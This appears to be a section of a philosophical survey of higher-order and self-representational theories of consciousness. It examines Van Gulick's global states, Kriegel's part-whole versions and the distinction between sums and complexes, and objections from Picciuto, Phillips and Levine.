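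It is less obvious that the mental state survives. Van Gulick uses a theory of content on which what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it. If many new systems use F once it is recruited, its content may change too, and many philosophers would say that a state with a different content and role is a different mental state. The unconscious perception of the tree would then have ended, and the neural activity that realised it would now help realise something else.

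Vraný (2017) argues in *Naturalizing the Unity of Consciousness* that when I reflect on what I am experiencing, the reflective state is a transformation of the original state and doesn't contain it as a proper part. His thesis concerns deliberate reflection, so it doesn't settle whether the original state is transformed or contained when a tree first becomes visible to someone.

If the first-order state F is transformed when it is recruited into the global state W, it doesn't survive as a piece of W, so it must be a part in some other sense. It may be a logical part, as the belief is of the gladness in Kriegel's example. But such a part doesn't exist separately before joining the whole, so "recruitment" would be a misleading name. Kriegel classifies the global state as an integrated complex, whose parts could outlast it, and this fits the other reading, on which F survives.

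Van Gulick probably does best to say that the neural activity survives along with some of its content. The tree that the person now consciously sees is what the unconscious perception was about, even though much else about that perception has changed. This also distinguishes his view from Rosenthal's, which allows F to become conscious without changing at all. Van Gulick can then answer the question about the desk lamp simply by saying that thinking about a lamp doesn't make it part of a brain-wide state.

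### Is availability enough?

Picciuto objects that Van Gulick explains consciousness by the wrong kind of property. Sugar in a bowl is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Similarly, a perception is globally available if various systems could use it. But my experience of red is happening now, and it seems strange that it should consist in what other systems could do.

The objection was already familiar from discussions of Peter Carruthers's theory, which requires only that F be available to the mind-reading system, the mental faculty that produces thoughts about one's own and other people's mental states. Like Van Gulick, Carruthers holds that a state's content depends on what its consumers can do with it. So once the perception of red is available to the mind-reading system, it acquires a second content, something like "seems red", in addition to "red". Philosophers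 call this the dual-content theory. Carruthers can answer Rosenthal's complaint about mere dispositions by saying that the disposition gives F a second content that it already has now.

On Carruthers's theory, a perception has its second content because of what the mind-reading system would do with it, much as a ten-pound note in a drawer has its value because of what shopkeepers would give for it. If every shop stopped accepting the note overnight, it would lose its value without any change in the paper. Similarly, the theory implies that if my mind-reading system stopped working while I looked at a tomato, my perception would lose its second content and stop being conscious, even if my visual system carried on exactly as before. David Jehle and Kriegel were among those who found it implausible that consciousness could depend on such a disposition.

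Picciuto thinks the problem is equally serious for Van Gulick. I don't find that convincing, because the workspace isn't like the drawer. The systems that use F are exchanging signals with it, and if they stopped, the activity in visual areas would change too. Van Gulick says the contents of the workspace are available to many systems and highly integrated with each other. Availability is a disposition, but this integration is actually happening.

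However, while ongoing signals explain how the global state can be occurrent (happening now), they don't explain why it is an awareness of F. That still depends on the idea that the systems linked to F have adapted to its content, which is a matter of their history and dispositions.

### Unnoticed jealousy

Josh Weisberg, a defender of Rosenthal's theory, doubts that implicit self-awareness is awareness in the ordinary sense. He imagines that he is jealous of someone without being aware of it in any way. The jealousy makes him rude, affects his moods, judgements and perceptions of the other person, and changes his heartbeat and breathing. His behaviour in turn affects how the jealousy develops. So the jealousy seems to be linked to a wide range of systems that respond to its content, which is what Van Gulick requires, yet it is unconscious.

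Kidd considers the reply that Weisberg does experience the jealousy and only fails to recognise it as jealousy. Even if that were right, he says, other cases would remain, including masked pictures, sounds too faint to notice and chronic pain that a person doesn't always report. Kidd takes all of these to be globally accessible in Van Gulick's sense.

The masked pictures are a poor counterexample. An unseen picture of a tree can influence how someone reads a word, but in the experiments Van Gulick describes, the activity it causes doesn't spread to the frontal cortex and back. That activity affects another process without being integrated with what the person is experiencing.

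Unconscious jealousy is harder to dismiss because it has wide effects, which affect it in turn. Van Gulick could say that it still isn't fully integrated, since I can't mention it when someone asks why I was rude, or allow for it when I judge the other person's work. But then he has to say why this gap matters. If it matters because I can't report the jealousy or reason about it, global workspace theorists can say the same without mentioning self-awareness. If it matters because I don't represent myself as jealous, he seems to need the explicit higher-order representation his theory was meant to avoid.

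Picciuto makes a similar point, that conscious awareness of a mental state seems to require an explicit representation of it. This is too strong as a general claim about awareness, because a cyclist can be aware of losing her balance, and lean to correct it, without having a thought about balance. But she would normally notice something if she paid attention, and the jealous man might not. Van Gulick has shown that a system can respond to the content of a state without describing the state, but not which of these responses make a person aware of it.

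### What the theory adds to the workspace

Van Gulick has kept this view. In *Consciousness and Self-awareness* (2022), he argues that implicit higher-order self-awareness is a pervasive feature of the integrated states that form in the global workspace. If such self-awareness is always present in those states, he and the workspace theorists will agree about which states are conscious, and no experiment that only sorts conscious from unconscious states could decide between them. The case for adding self-awareness to workspace theory therefore depends on what it explains. Van Gulick thinks workspace theory is more promising about what consciousness does than about its subjective side. Implicit self-awareness is supposed to help with the subjective side by explaining why a broadcast perception is an experience for someone.

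In *Experienced wholeness*, which also discusses Van Gulick's theory, the philosopher Wanja Wiese concludes that a single global state is neither necessary nor sufficient for an adequate account of why experience is unified, as when a person hears music and sees dancers together. Wiese (2017) compares the problem of unity to a puzzle associated with the philosopher F. H. Bradley. If a relation joins two things, something must apparently join the relation to each of them, and so on without end. Likewise, if the togetherness of the music and the dancers is a further thing that I experience, it seems that something must unite it with the other two. Saying that there is only one conscious state appears to stop the series, but Wiese argues that it leaves the original problem unsolved and creates new ones.

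Van Gulick could accept this conclusion and keep his account of how a perception becomes conscious, since that is a separate question, but he would lose an argument for his account. He notes that theorists disagree about whether information becomes conscious by being unified or is unified because it is conscious. His theory adopts the first view, and if Wiese is right, the fact that experience is unified gives little reason to accept it.

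Work on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, has produced a more concrete suggestion. *Learning to be conscious* (2019) counts Van Gulick's theory as an attempt to reconcile the workspace with higher-order theory. It also mentions a related argument by Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith that the workspace needs metacognition because different systems often send it conflicting information. In fog, for example, my eyes and ears may give different estimates of how far away a car is. To combine these sensibly, the brain needs some estimate of how reliable each sense is at the moment.

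An estimate of this kind is higher-order because it is about the perception rather than the car, but it is far simpler than a thought about oneself. It would give Van Gulick a more definite example of implicit awareness than the rats do, and neuroscientists can look for it. But if they found that the brain carries the estimate in a separate signal, the global state would have one part that represents the perception and another that is the perception, which is the arrangement Gennaro started with.

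## 2002 to 2007: Mere sums, integrated complexes and the charge of renaming higher-order theory

Gennaro and Van Gulick agree that a conscious state has parts, but they disagree about what makes those parts one state. Uriah Kriegel worked on this question from 2002 on. In the second version of *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness* (2007), he set out eleven ways a conscious state might be related to the awareness of it. He wanted one that fit a naturalistic account of representation and differed from Rosenthal's theory in more than wording.

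On an extrinsic theory, F and H could each occur without the other. Kriegel wanted to replace this independence with a constitutive relation, one that doesn't merely happen to hold. Identity is the strongest such relation. Parthood is another, and some philosophers, including David Armstrong and David Lewis, think of it as partial identity, in the sense that my hand, for example, is neither identical to me nor wholly distinct from me.

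### The eleven versions

The table restates Kriegel's versions in terms of F, H and W, and gives his verdict on each.

| Version | What a conscious state requires | Kriegel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W represents itself, so H is W | Rejects it: nothing causes itself |
| 2 | H is a proper part of W and represents W | Rejects it: a whole can't cause its own part |
| 4 | F and H are proper parts of W, and H represents F | Promising, but perhaps only verbally new |
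| 6 | F is the conscious state and a proper part of H, which represents F | Rejects it as unmotivated |
| 3, 5, 7 | Any of several of the structures above | Safe, but too mixed |
| 8 | As in 4, and H represents W by representing F | Clearly new, but has problems of its own |
| 9 | As in 4, and W is a mere sum | Rejects it |
| 10 | As in 4, and W is a complex | Keeps it |
| 11 | 8 and 10 together | Promising if the problems of 8 can be solved |

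Version 1 is Brentano's idea, and Kriegel himself had defended it in a 2003 paper. Versions 1 and 2 conflict with causal theories of content.

In version 6, which Kobes proposed, the awareness contains the seeing. Kriegel objects that nothing in ordinary experience suggests this, except perhaps during introspection, when a person attends to the experience itself. He adds that our whole conscious life would then take place on the "second floor", because the overall conscious state would be about another mental state. This second objection applies only if the state that contains F is the conscious one. But in version 6 as he defines it, the conscious state is F, which is about the tomato. In version 7, which is meant to cover all the earlier versions, F is still inside H, but H is now the conscious state.

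That structure, a whole that represents one of its own parts, is also the best fit for Van Gulick's theory, because his global state has no separate part that plays H's role. Kriegel nevertheless classes the theory with version 10.

Versions 3, 5 and 7 are disjunctive, meaning they let a conscious state have any one of several structures. This makes them less likely to be false. Kriegel thinks it also makes them poor theories, because consciousness appears to be a natural kind, like gold, whose instances share an underlying nature. He doesn't argue for this at length, and consciousness could instead be like jade, which looked like one kind of stone until chemists found that the name covers two minerals.

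### The charge of renaming

This leaves version 4, in which one part represents another, as in Gennaro's view. Kriegel himself raises the main objection to it, which is that it may differ "only superficially, perhaps even just verbally" from the higher-order theory it was supposed to replace.

The objection is that the unity of Gennaro's W is merely notional. If W exists whenever F and H do, Rosenthal and the part-whole theorist will agree about which cases include a conscious state. They will differ only over whether to call F alone "conscious" or F and H together.

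The match with Rosenthal's own theory isn't perfect, since he thinks H can produce an experience even when there is no F. Woolley calls this the non-relational form of higher-order thought theory. According to the relational form, there is a conscious experience only if F and H both exist and stand in the right relation. So the exact charge is that a theory on which W is just F plus H agrees with relational higher-order thought theory in every possible case and differs only in how it uses the word "conscious".

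### Sums and complexes

Kriegel's answer uses a distinction from the philosopher Peter Simons, who wrote a book on parts and wholes. A mere sum exists as long as its parts do. The sum of my left shoe and the Eiffel Tower, if there is such a thing, will last until one of them is gone, no matter how far apart they are. A complex exists only while its parts are connected in a certain way. If a chemist breaks the bonds in a water molecule, the molecule no longer exists, but two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom remain. Kriegel also gives the example of the state of Hawaii, which would cease to exist if its government dissolved permanently, even though every island would remain.

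He defines a whole as a mere sum if it can cease to exist only when one of its parts does, and as a complex if it can cease to exist even though all its parts still exist.

In version 9, which Kriegel attributes to Gennaro, W is a mere sum, so F and H are enough for W to exist. In version 10, W exists only if a psychologically real process has integrated F and H. Conscious inference is one familiar process of this kind. For example, someone who believes that a wall is white and also believes that it is rectangular can conclude that it is white and rectangular. The process that integrates F and H would probably be different, and Kriegel later looked for it in the way the brain binds information.

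If F and H occur without being integrated, then, other things being equal, the person has a conscious state according to Rosenthal but not according to version 10. The two views therefore disagree about when people are conscious, so Kriegel has answered the charge that he merely renamed higher-order theory.

But it is the demand for integration that answers the charge, not the claim that W is a complex. Kriegel sets three conditions on a relation that turns parts into a complex. The whole must depend on the relation for its existence and identity, none of the parts may depend on it in this way, and the relation must not be merely spatial or temporal. Suppose a whole consists of F and H for as long as they use the same amount of oxygen. That relation meets all three conditions, but nobody would suppose that it has anything to do with consciousness. A theory therefore needs a complex whose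 parts are joined by a relation that matters to the mind.

Kriegel also says that version 10 removes the independence of F and H by positing an essential connection between them. His own conditions rule this out, because they don't allow either part to depend on the relation. F and H could each exist without being integrated, just as a hydrogen atom can exist outside a water molecule, and only W needs the connection. So F and H remain as independent as they are for Rosenthal, and Kriegel has added a requirement for consciousness.

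### Does representation already make a complex?

It might seem that W could never be a mere sum, because H represents F and W exists only if that relation holds. Gennaro's whole would then be a complex too.

Kriegel replies that representing F is essential to H. If H stopped representing F, it would cease to exist, and W would lose a part. F and H could therefore never both survive without W, so W would still be a mere sum.

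This reply is doubtful if H can exist with no target. Suppose stray activity in my brain produces the thought "I am seeing red" when I am seeing nothing. The thought has its usual content, but there is no F for it to be about. This suggests that H needs its content to be H, but doesn't need a link to an actual first-order state.

In this example F is missing, so the sum doesn't exist either, and the example isn't yet a counterexample to Kriegel. But suppose that stray activity produces the thought while, by coincidence, I am also seeing red. Then F and H both exist, but on a causal theory of content H still isn't about F, because F didn't help produce it. Similarly, someone who hallucinates a tomato isn't seeing a real one, even if a real tomato happens to be in front of her. F and H can therefore exist whether or not H represents F, so representation meets Kriegel's conditions for a complex-making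 relation.

Kriegel could answer that a thought's origin is essential to it, much as many philosophers believe that nobody could have had different parents. On this view, the thought produced by stray activity is a different thought from the one F would have caused. That saves his reply, but it also means that this particular H could not have existed without F, so he could no longer object that version 9 makes F and H "completely independent of each other".

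The charge of renaming remains whichever answer is right. If representation is enough to make W a complex, then Rosenthal's F and H also form a complex whenever H is about F, and the only difference is that he would not call that complex the conscious state.

### Gennaro's reply

Gennaro responded to Kriegel's paper by arguing that the whole in his own account is a complex rather than a sum. Kriegel acknowledges the response in a note and grants that some passages in Gennaro's 1996 book suggest the same view.

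If representation makes a complex, Gennaro is right, but his view is no further from Rosenthal's. Picciuto points out that Gennaro doesn't explain how a complex differs from a mere conjunction of two states. Gennaro says that F and H must be "importantly related", but Rosenthal thinks so too. In *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory*, a reply to the philosophers Adams and Shreve, Gennaro writes that it is "best to think of" H as part of a complex state that includes its target. This could mean that the description is the most accurate one of the mind, which is how Picciuto reads similar passages, or that it is a convenient way to count states, as Kriegel suspected.

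If Gennaro made the neural feedback he describes a requirement for consciousness, his view would be a form of version 10.

Gennaro and Kriegel would still disagree about whether H is unconscious. Kriegel says that if it makes sense to call parts of states conscious at all, then presumably they are conscious because they belong to a conscious state. Here he assumes the step from whole to part that Gennaro calls a fallacy.

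### The reflective blindsighter

To show that integration matters, Kriegel needs a case in which F and H are both present but the person is not conscious of what she sees. He adapts one from the philosopher Charles Siewert. Blindsight patients usually guess what is in their blind field when an experimenter prompts them. Siewert imagined a patient who can prompt herself. When an X is in her blind field, she judges that it is there and can then make a second judgement about the first, but she has no visual experience of the X.

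According to Kriegel, such a person may have an unconscious perception of the X and a higher-order judgement about it. The sum of the two exists, so version 9 wrongly implies that she consciously sees the X. Version 10 doesn't imply this, because no cognitive process has integrated the perception with the judgement.

But as Kriegel first describes the patient, her higher-order judgement is about her judgement that there is an X, not about her perception, so version 9 doesn't imply that the perception is conscious. Kriegel notes that the two judgements can form a complex of their own. This gives the sensible result that the patient consciously thinks there is an X without consciously seeing one. Rosenthal can say the same, since the patient's higher-order judgement represents her thinking and not her seeing.

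The example is more threatening if the patient judges "I am seeing an X". An extrinsic theorist can then ask how she arrived at this judgement. If she inferred it from the fact that her hunches are usually right, she is like the therapy patient who infers that she is angry. Rosenthal excludes such judgements, and a defender of version 9 could do the same. Kriegel's extrinsic theory requires H to be an "appropriate" representation of F, whereas version 9 as he writes it requires only a representation.

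Suppose instead that she makes the judgement without any inference that she is aware of, and that it represents her as seeing an X of a particular colour and shape. Rosenthal holds that what a state is like for someone depends on how she is aware of it, so he could say that this patient does experience seeing an X. This may sound odd, because the example stipulated that she has no such experience. But it isn't obvious that someone could be aware of herself as seeing, in just the way the rest of us are, and still have no experience of seeing.

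Even if she could, we would not know that a lack of integration was the reason. Her perception does affect her judgement, or she would not be right about the X. Kriegel says this isn't integration of the relevant kind. Because the case is imagined, the only evidence for his claim is that she doesn't consciously see the X, which is what the lack of integration was supposed to explain. The example would support version 10 only if we could detect integration without first finding out whether the person is conscious.

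### New causal powers

Kriegel believes that experimenters should be able to distinguish an integrated complex from a mere sum. When a real process unifies two states, he says, the whole should presumably have causal powers that a mere sum would lack. In chemistry, for example, water puts fires out, even though hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a fire.

Adams and Shreve asked Gennaro how something that isn't conscious could give consciousness to something else that isn't conscious either. New powers in the whole would also help answer this question, since wholes often do things that none of their parts can do alone.

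However, Kriegel doesn't say in the paper what new powers W would have, and it is unclear how much they would prove. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, without becoming one person. An extrinsic theorist could likewise describe anything experimenters found F and H doing together as the joint work of two states. The experiment might still show whether people are conscious when H represents F but the two are not integrated, which is the factual question on which Kriegel and Rosenthal differ.

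The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that neither Kriegel nor Van Gulick fully explains why integration should lead to consciousness. It offers a reconstruction based on the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Someone may at first see only curved lines. Then her brain finds that the lines fit the concept of a rabbit, and the figure seems to have a front and a back. She now has one perceptual state that represents both a shape and a rabbit. Perhaps the brain can similarly apply the concept of seeing to a perception, producing one state that represents the rabbit and also represents the person as seeing something rabbit-like.

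This model helps show how two contents could become one state, but it is less helpful on consciousness, because the person was presumably conscious of the lines before she saw the rabbit. The concept of a rabbit also changes how the lines look to her, and it is hard to say what adding the concept of seeing would change. The model may not describe a complex in Kriegel's sense either. He says in a note that in cognitive integration a single state "supersedes" the separate ones. If a new state replaces F and H, they aren't parts that could survive its end in the way that atoms survive the end of a molecule.

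### Immediacy

Kriegel argues that part-whole theories also do better than Rosenthal's higher-order theory on immediacy, intrinsicness and causal efficacy. These advantages could come from integration, or simply from calling W the conscious state instead of F.

Kriegel's main argument about immediacy is that no process leads from W to the awareness of it, because W doesn't exist until H does. This is just as true if W is a mere sum. In fact, he presents it as an advantage of version 7, which requires no integration.

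Integration is more useful for a problem that Kobes raised. As Weisberg and Rosenthal explain the extrinsic theory, F is conscious only if the person's awareness of F seems unmediated, so she can't be aware of any inference that leads to that awareness. Kobes imagined that feedback training or neurosurgery made someone aware of the inference that produces H. Under Rosenthal's rule, F would then stop being conscious. But it is hard to believe that a pain would stop being conscious because the person had learned more about how her mind works.

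Rosenthal can't drop the rule, because he needs it to exclude the anger that a patient learns about from her therapist. Kriegel considers whether Rosenthal could instead say that a state is conscious when the awareness of it comes from something other than the state itself. That would absurdly make any state that produced an awareness of itself unconscious.

A theory that requires integration doesn't need the rule. The therapy patient's thought is about her anger, but no process has integrated the thought with the anger, so the anger stays unconscious. In Kobes's example, the surgery makes the person aware of an inference without disturbing the integration of F and H, so the pain stays conscious. This gives version 10 an advantage over both Rosenthal's theory and version 9, provided that someone can say what integration is.

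Integration might also explain why thoughts about the body don't make bodily states conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal consider a person who thinks, "I, myself, am in a state of metabolizing bilirubin". Her liver may well be in that state, but her thought doesn't make the state conscious. They suggest that liver states can't trigger the right kind of thought, or that such a thought would never seem unmediated. Kriegel could say that cognitive processes integrate mental states only with each other, and liver states aren't mental.

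### Intrinsicness and causal efficacy

Kriegel defends intrinsicness by distinguishing relational properties from extrinsic ones. Having an arm is relational, because it relates me to my arm. But it isn't extrinsic, because my arm is part of me. In the same way, W's relation to H is not a relation to anything outside W.

This argument requires only that H be part of W, so it works for mere sums too. That requirement is very easy to satisfy. If Ann is taller than Bob, that is extrinsic to Ann but intrinsic to the pair. Any relation between two things becomes internal if we count the two as one thing. Kriegel also says in this part of the paper that a conscious state is conscious because it represents itself, although one of the attractions he claimed for version 10 was that it didn't require self-representation.

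Kriegel's argument that Rosenthal's theory leaves consciousness with no causal role is modelled on an earlier debate about mental content. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge persuaded many philosophers that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. This raised the worry that content could not influence what people do. Kriegel admits that no solution has satisfied everyone.

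He thinks it would be a serious problem if consciousness had no effects. That would violate Alexander's dictum, which holds that to exist is to have causal effects. And if we can know only about things that affect us, we couldn't know that consciousness exists.

Counting H as part of the conscious state avoids this result, since H has effects. For example, H may lead me to say that I am seeing red. But H has the same effects in Rosenthal's theory, where it is a separate state, so he can also say that the awareness of F has effects, even if F gains no new powers by being its object. Calling W the conscious state only credits W with the effects that H already had. Kriegel's account would offer more if integration gave F and H new powers, but he claims this without giving details.

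### The extrinsic theorist's options

An extrinsic theorist could also accept integration. She could say that F is conscious if and only if H represents F and a cognitive process integrates them, but that F alone is the conscious state. She would then agree with version 10 about every case, and the charge of renaming would apply to both views.

Rosenthal has a reason not to take this option. Weisberg and Rosenthal hold that a person's awareness of her own state is enough to make it conscious if the awareness seems direct. If I am aware of seeing red in this way, it would be strange to say that my seeing is unconscious because some process hasn't integrated it with the awareness. Kriegel can say this because he treats awareness as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. He then has to explain why someone could be aware of her seeing in a way that seems entirely direct and still not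 see consciously.

Woolley defends Rosenthal's theory without claiming that it is the best one. He concludes that Gennaro and Kriegel give its adherents no sufficient reason to abandon it. Gennaro ended a 2015 defence of his own view by calling it superior to Rosenthal's, "or at least just as plausible". Kriegel has the stronger case, because integration offers a way to handle the therapy patient and Kobes's surgery. But it depends on a process that he has not yet described in detail and that an extrinsic theorist could borrow.

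### Higher-order theories under another name

Kriegel's name for his approach, "same-order monitoring theory", suggests that it does without higher-order representation. Picciuto thinks the name is misleading, because on all of these views one representation is about another. They differ only in whether the higher-order representation is inside the conscious state or outside it. He therefore divides higher-order theories into extrinsic and intrinsic ones, and places Gennaro, Van Gulick and Kriegel in the intrinsic group.

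None of them has much reason to object. Gennaro calls his own view "an intrinsic version of HOT theory", and Van Gulick put "higher-order" into the name of his global states. Kriegel says in a note that even a state that represents itself is higher-order in one sense, since it represents a representation. He thinks the choice of words has no metaphysical significance.

The name "self-representational", which philosophers also use for these theories, is harder to justify. In version 10, H represents F and a real process unites them, but nothing represents the whole, W. To remedy this, Kriegel adds version 8, in which H represents the whole by representing a part of it, as a painting can represent a cabinet by showing only its front door.

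## 2005 to 2014: Does representing a part of a state represent the whole?

In version 8, H represents F directly and thereby represents W indirectly. Besides the painting of a cabinet, Kriegel mentions perception, which can also represent a cabinet by representing its front door.

Kriegel needs something like this to avoid the causal obstacle. F can cause H, and if representing F is also a way of representing W, then W doesn't have to cause its own part. He points out in a note that version 8 is a form of version 2, which he had rejected because of that obstacle.

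### From a part to the whole

The 2007 paper introduces the idea by example, and Kriegel returns to it in his 2009 book, *Subjective Consciousness*. *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* (Phillips 2014) states the principle behind the examples: if X represents Y, and Y is highly integrated into a complex object Z, then X indirectly represents Z. In one of the book's examples, we see only the near surface of an apple, but it is natural to say that we thereby see the apple.

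If X is H, Y is F and Z is W, then H indirectly represents W. But according to the theory, W represents itself, and so far only H represents W. *Subjektivität und Selbstrepräsentationalismus*, a German paper on the theory, quotes the book's summary of the remaining step, which is that the person's representation of her state has to be "grounded in that state itself, such that the state is self-representing". In other words, W represents whatever H represents, because H is part of W.

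A whole represents what one of its parts represents in some cases but not in others. An atlas with a map of France in it represents France, but a suitcase with the same map in it doesn't. Presumably the map belongs to the atlas in a way that it doesn't belong to the suitcase, so Kriegel needs the parts to be integrated here as well.

### Kriegel's own doubts

Kriegel raised four difficulties for version 8 when he proposed it:

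1. Someone has to explain the difference between direct and indirect representation.
2. Cabinets are objects, and it is unclear how the idea applies to states and events.
3. Representing a part sometimes amounts to representing the whole and sometimes doesn't. Some fact has to settle which.
4. What a person represents only indirectly may not be strictly given in consciousness. If so, the indirect content has no bearing on the structure of her experience.

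He credits the second to Dan Zahavi and the fourth to Paul Raymont.

In another note, Kriegel suggests that integration determines whether a part can stand in for its whole. A picture of a cabinet's door can also be a picture of the cabinet, because the door and frame have to be connected in a specific way for the whole to work as a cabinet. If the cabinet were a mere sum of its door and frame, the picture would show only the door. By the same reasoning, H can represent W only if W is a complex rather than a mere sum. This is why he thinks versions 8 and 10 may reinforce each other when he combines them in version 11.

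However, Kriegel wavers in the note on whether integration is sufficient. He first writes that representing a part of a complex does represent the complex, which would make integration sufficient, but then adds in brackets that it may at least be a necessary condition. The theory needs a sufficient condition, because a necessary one would only let us identify cases where H fails to represent W. Phillips's principle is the stronger claim that integration is sufficient.

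Even the weaker claim is doubtful. A photograph of the near side of a heap of stones is a photograph of the heap, just as a photograph of the near side of an apple is a photograph of the apple. Yet the heap isn't a complex in Kriegel's sense, because spatial relations alone make the stones a heap.

### Too many wholes

Phillips offers counterexamples to the principle. He also argues that we can explain the apple and similar cases without indirect representation, and that such an explanation is better than Kriegel's in several ways. He concludes that Kriegel's theory of consciousness is implausible.

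A car's fuel gauge illustrates how the principle can count too much as representation. The gauge represents how full the tank is. The tank is highly integrated into the car, since the car would cease to exist if someone took it apart for good, even if every piece survived. So the gauge indirectly represents the car. But the gauge is also part of the car, and if a well-integrated whole represents whatever its parts represent, the car represents itself. Nobody would ordinarily say this. The needle's position depends on the petrol, and a driver can't use it to learn about the gearbox.

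Kriegel could object that a gauge means something only because people interpret it. According to Levine, the book requires a conscious state to represent itself "non-derivatively", which is how minds, but not printed words, represent things. But Kriegel relies on paintings, which also depend on people to interpret them.

The example doesn't need an interpreter. Nerve endings in the wall of the carotid artery, in the neck, respond to blood pressure, and on most naturalistic theories their signals represent it. The artery is about as well integrated into the body as a part can be, so these signals would represent the whole body, and the body would thereby represent itself.

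Kriegel can add further conditions so that cars and bodies don't count as conscious. But if they represent themselves, self-representation does little to distinguish conscious states from everything else.

The principle also implies that H represents too many things. F is integrated into the visual system, the brain and the person as well as W, so H would represent all of these. This conflicts with another of the book's requirements, that a conscious state represent itself "specifically", by picking out that very state rather than whatever fits a general description. Kriegel could reply that representing a part amounts to representing the whole only when the whole has the kind of integration found in W. He would then need a reason for this that is independent of the theory, and the cabinet example can't provide one, because screws and hinges hold a cabinet together rather than that kind of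 integration.

Finally, the book requires a state to represent itself "essentially", the way "I" and "me" pick out the speaker. Suppose a woman finds an old photograph of her own front door and doesn't recognise the door. The photograph may represent her house, but she can't tell from it that the house is hers. Similarly, H could represent W without representing it as the state H belongs to. The principle specifies which thing H represents, but Kriegel also needs H to represent it in a first-person way.

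### Seeing an apple

Even if the principle is false, we still need to explain why we say that we see apples and houses. Levine doubts that the visual system literally represents a whole house when someone sees its front. He suggests that the person sees the front and, on that basis, represents the whole house in thought. On this view, there are two representations, and neither has both a direct and an indirect content.

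If conscious states work like this, H represents F and some further thought represents W. If that thought is a separate state, the theory is extrinsic after all. If it is another part of W, it faces the same causal obstacle that indirect representation was supposed to avoid.

Levine's suggestion may make ordinary seeing too intellectual. An apple looks like a solid thing with a back before anyone stops to think about it. It may be better to say that vision represents the apple directly, from one side. This account also avoids indirect representation, because the perception isn't first about a surface and then about the apple.

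This second explanation could help Kriegel. Only light from the near side of the apple reaches my eye, so a causal theory of perception must already allow that the whole apple causes my perception when its front does. Perhaps W likewise causes H when F does, and H can represent W as directly as my perception represents the apple.

But the apple was there, front and back, before I looked at it, whereas in Kriegel's answer to the problem of immediacy, W doesn't exist until H does. So when F first causes H, F isn't yet part of W, and W can't be causing H through F. Kriegel could say that F goes on sustaining H afterwards, but H would then represent only F at first and W slightly later. W would therefore begin as a state that doesn't represent itself, and on his theory it would not yet be conscious.

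A closer parallel than the apple would be a photograph of an empty room that somebody later hangs in the same room. The photograph represents the room and is now one of the things in it, but it doesn't show itself.

### The part that nothing represents

Kriegel considers this omission serious because of his main argument against Rosenthal in the 2009 book. He distinguishes two aspects of what an experience is like. When I look at a ripe tomato, the qualitative character of my experience is the reddish way things are for me, and its subjective character is the fact that things are any way for me at all. Subjective character consists in my awareness of the experience. Kriegel holds that it is "phenomenologically manifest", meaning that it is part of what the experience is like. On a representational theory, it can be manifest only if something represents it. Rosenthal's H normally goes unrepresented,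 so Kriegel concludes that Rosenthal has left out a part of experience.

Kriegel argues that if subjective character were not manifest, we could not know that every conscious state has it. We couldn't learn this by introspection, he says, because we introspect only a small fraction of our experiences. Introspecting also makes us aware of the experience, so it might create the awareness we then find.

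Levine replies that if we find subjective character whenever we look, in all sorts of circumstances, that is good evidence that it is also there when we don't. To the worry that introspection creates what it finds, he answers that on Rosenthal's theory introspection adds a third-order thought, which reveals the second-order one, and there is no reason to think that adding the third creates the second. This answer works against Kriegel, who agrees that ordinary experience already includes a second-order awareness. It would be less effective against a first-order theorist like Dretske, who could say that introspection produces all the higher-order awareness there is.

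But if Kriegel is right that the awareness has to be manifest, representing W indirectly doesn't guarantee it. Something can represent a whole without representing every part, as a painting of a closed cabinet represents the cabinet but not the shelves inside it, and H is the part of W that H doesn't represent directly. Even if the indirect content did extend to H, it would do so only as a view of an apple extends to the apple's far side, which nobody sees. Raymont's doubt about indirect content, the last of the four in Kriegel's list, is therefore most serious here.

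Levine thinks the problem "strikes at the heart" of the theory. He argues that if the person isn't aware of H, the theory doesn't differ fundamentally from standard higher-order theory. That is a little too strong, because requiring integration affects which states are conscious. But his point holds for the advantage that Kriegel claimed in the book, since the person would be no more aware of H than on Rosenthal's view.

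Kriegel mentions the problem late in the book and, according to Levine, treats it as relatively unimportant. He had dealt earlier with a similar question. On his account, a conscious state of seeing a tomato has two contents, one about the tomato and one about the seeing, and someone might ask what makes the second conscious. Kriegel answers that any content of a conscious state is conscious. Levine allows this use of "conscious", but objects that being conscious in this sense doesn't make the person aware of the content, except by proxy. Kriegel can't easily dismiss the objection, because he explains awareness as representation, and belonging to a conscious state isn't the same as being represented. Gennaro could easily accept the point, since he never thought that we are aware of H in ordinary perception.

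Two other ways of representing H raise problems. If H represented itself directly, the causal obstacle would return, and the part-whole structure would no longer help explain how self-representation is possible. If W contained a second higher-order part that represented H, a third would be needed to represent the second, and so on. Around 1900, the American philosopher Josiah Royce described a similar series. A perfect map of England drawn on English soil would have to include the map itself, the map's picture of the map, and so on without end.

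A part can sometimes represent the whole without leaving a remainder. "Every sentence in this book is in English" covers itself if it appears in the book, because it is general. Kriegel can't use this solution, because he excludes general descriptions such as "all the mental states I'm now occupying". F and H might instead represent each other, perhaps through feedback in the brain. Each part of W would then be represented without having to represent itself. But F would have to be about the awareness of seeing as well as the tomato, and nothing in the experience of looking at a tomato suggests this. W also includes the connection between F and H, which neither of them would represent.

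Closer integration doesn't seem to help either. If F continues to represent the tomato and H continues to represent F, Levine sees no sense in which they are a single psychological state. If their contents merge, the result no longer has two psychological parts, so H has no distinct part to represent as a stand-in for the whole. He writes that trying to keep two distinct parts while treating them as one state "exchanges the mystery of consciousness for the mystery of the Trinity".

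### The reception of the book

In *Précis of Subjective consciousness* (2011), his opening contribution to a *Philosophical Studies* symposium on the book, Kriegel still defined a conscious state as one that represents itself in the right way. Van Gulick criticized the book in *Subjective consciousness and self-representation* (2012), and Kriegel replied to him and the other critics in *In defense of self-representationalism* (2012).

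Gertler (2012), in *Conscious states as objects of awareness*, examines Kriegel's thesis that conscious states are states their subject is aware of. She argues that his case for it leaves room for a less radical view of how consciousness and awareness are related, and that the central benefits of self-representationalism don't depend on the thesis. If she is right, self-representationalists didn't need to find a way to make H represent W.

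Levine had also raised a different objection, which Kriegel discusses in *Self-Representationalism and the Explanatory Gap* under the name "just more representation". A perception can represent a tomato unconsciously, as in blindsight, so it is hard to see why adding one more representation, this time of the perception, should produce an experience. The problem would remain even if H represented every part of W.

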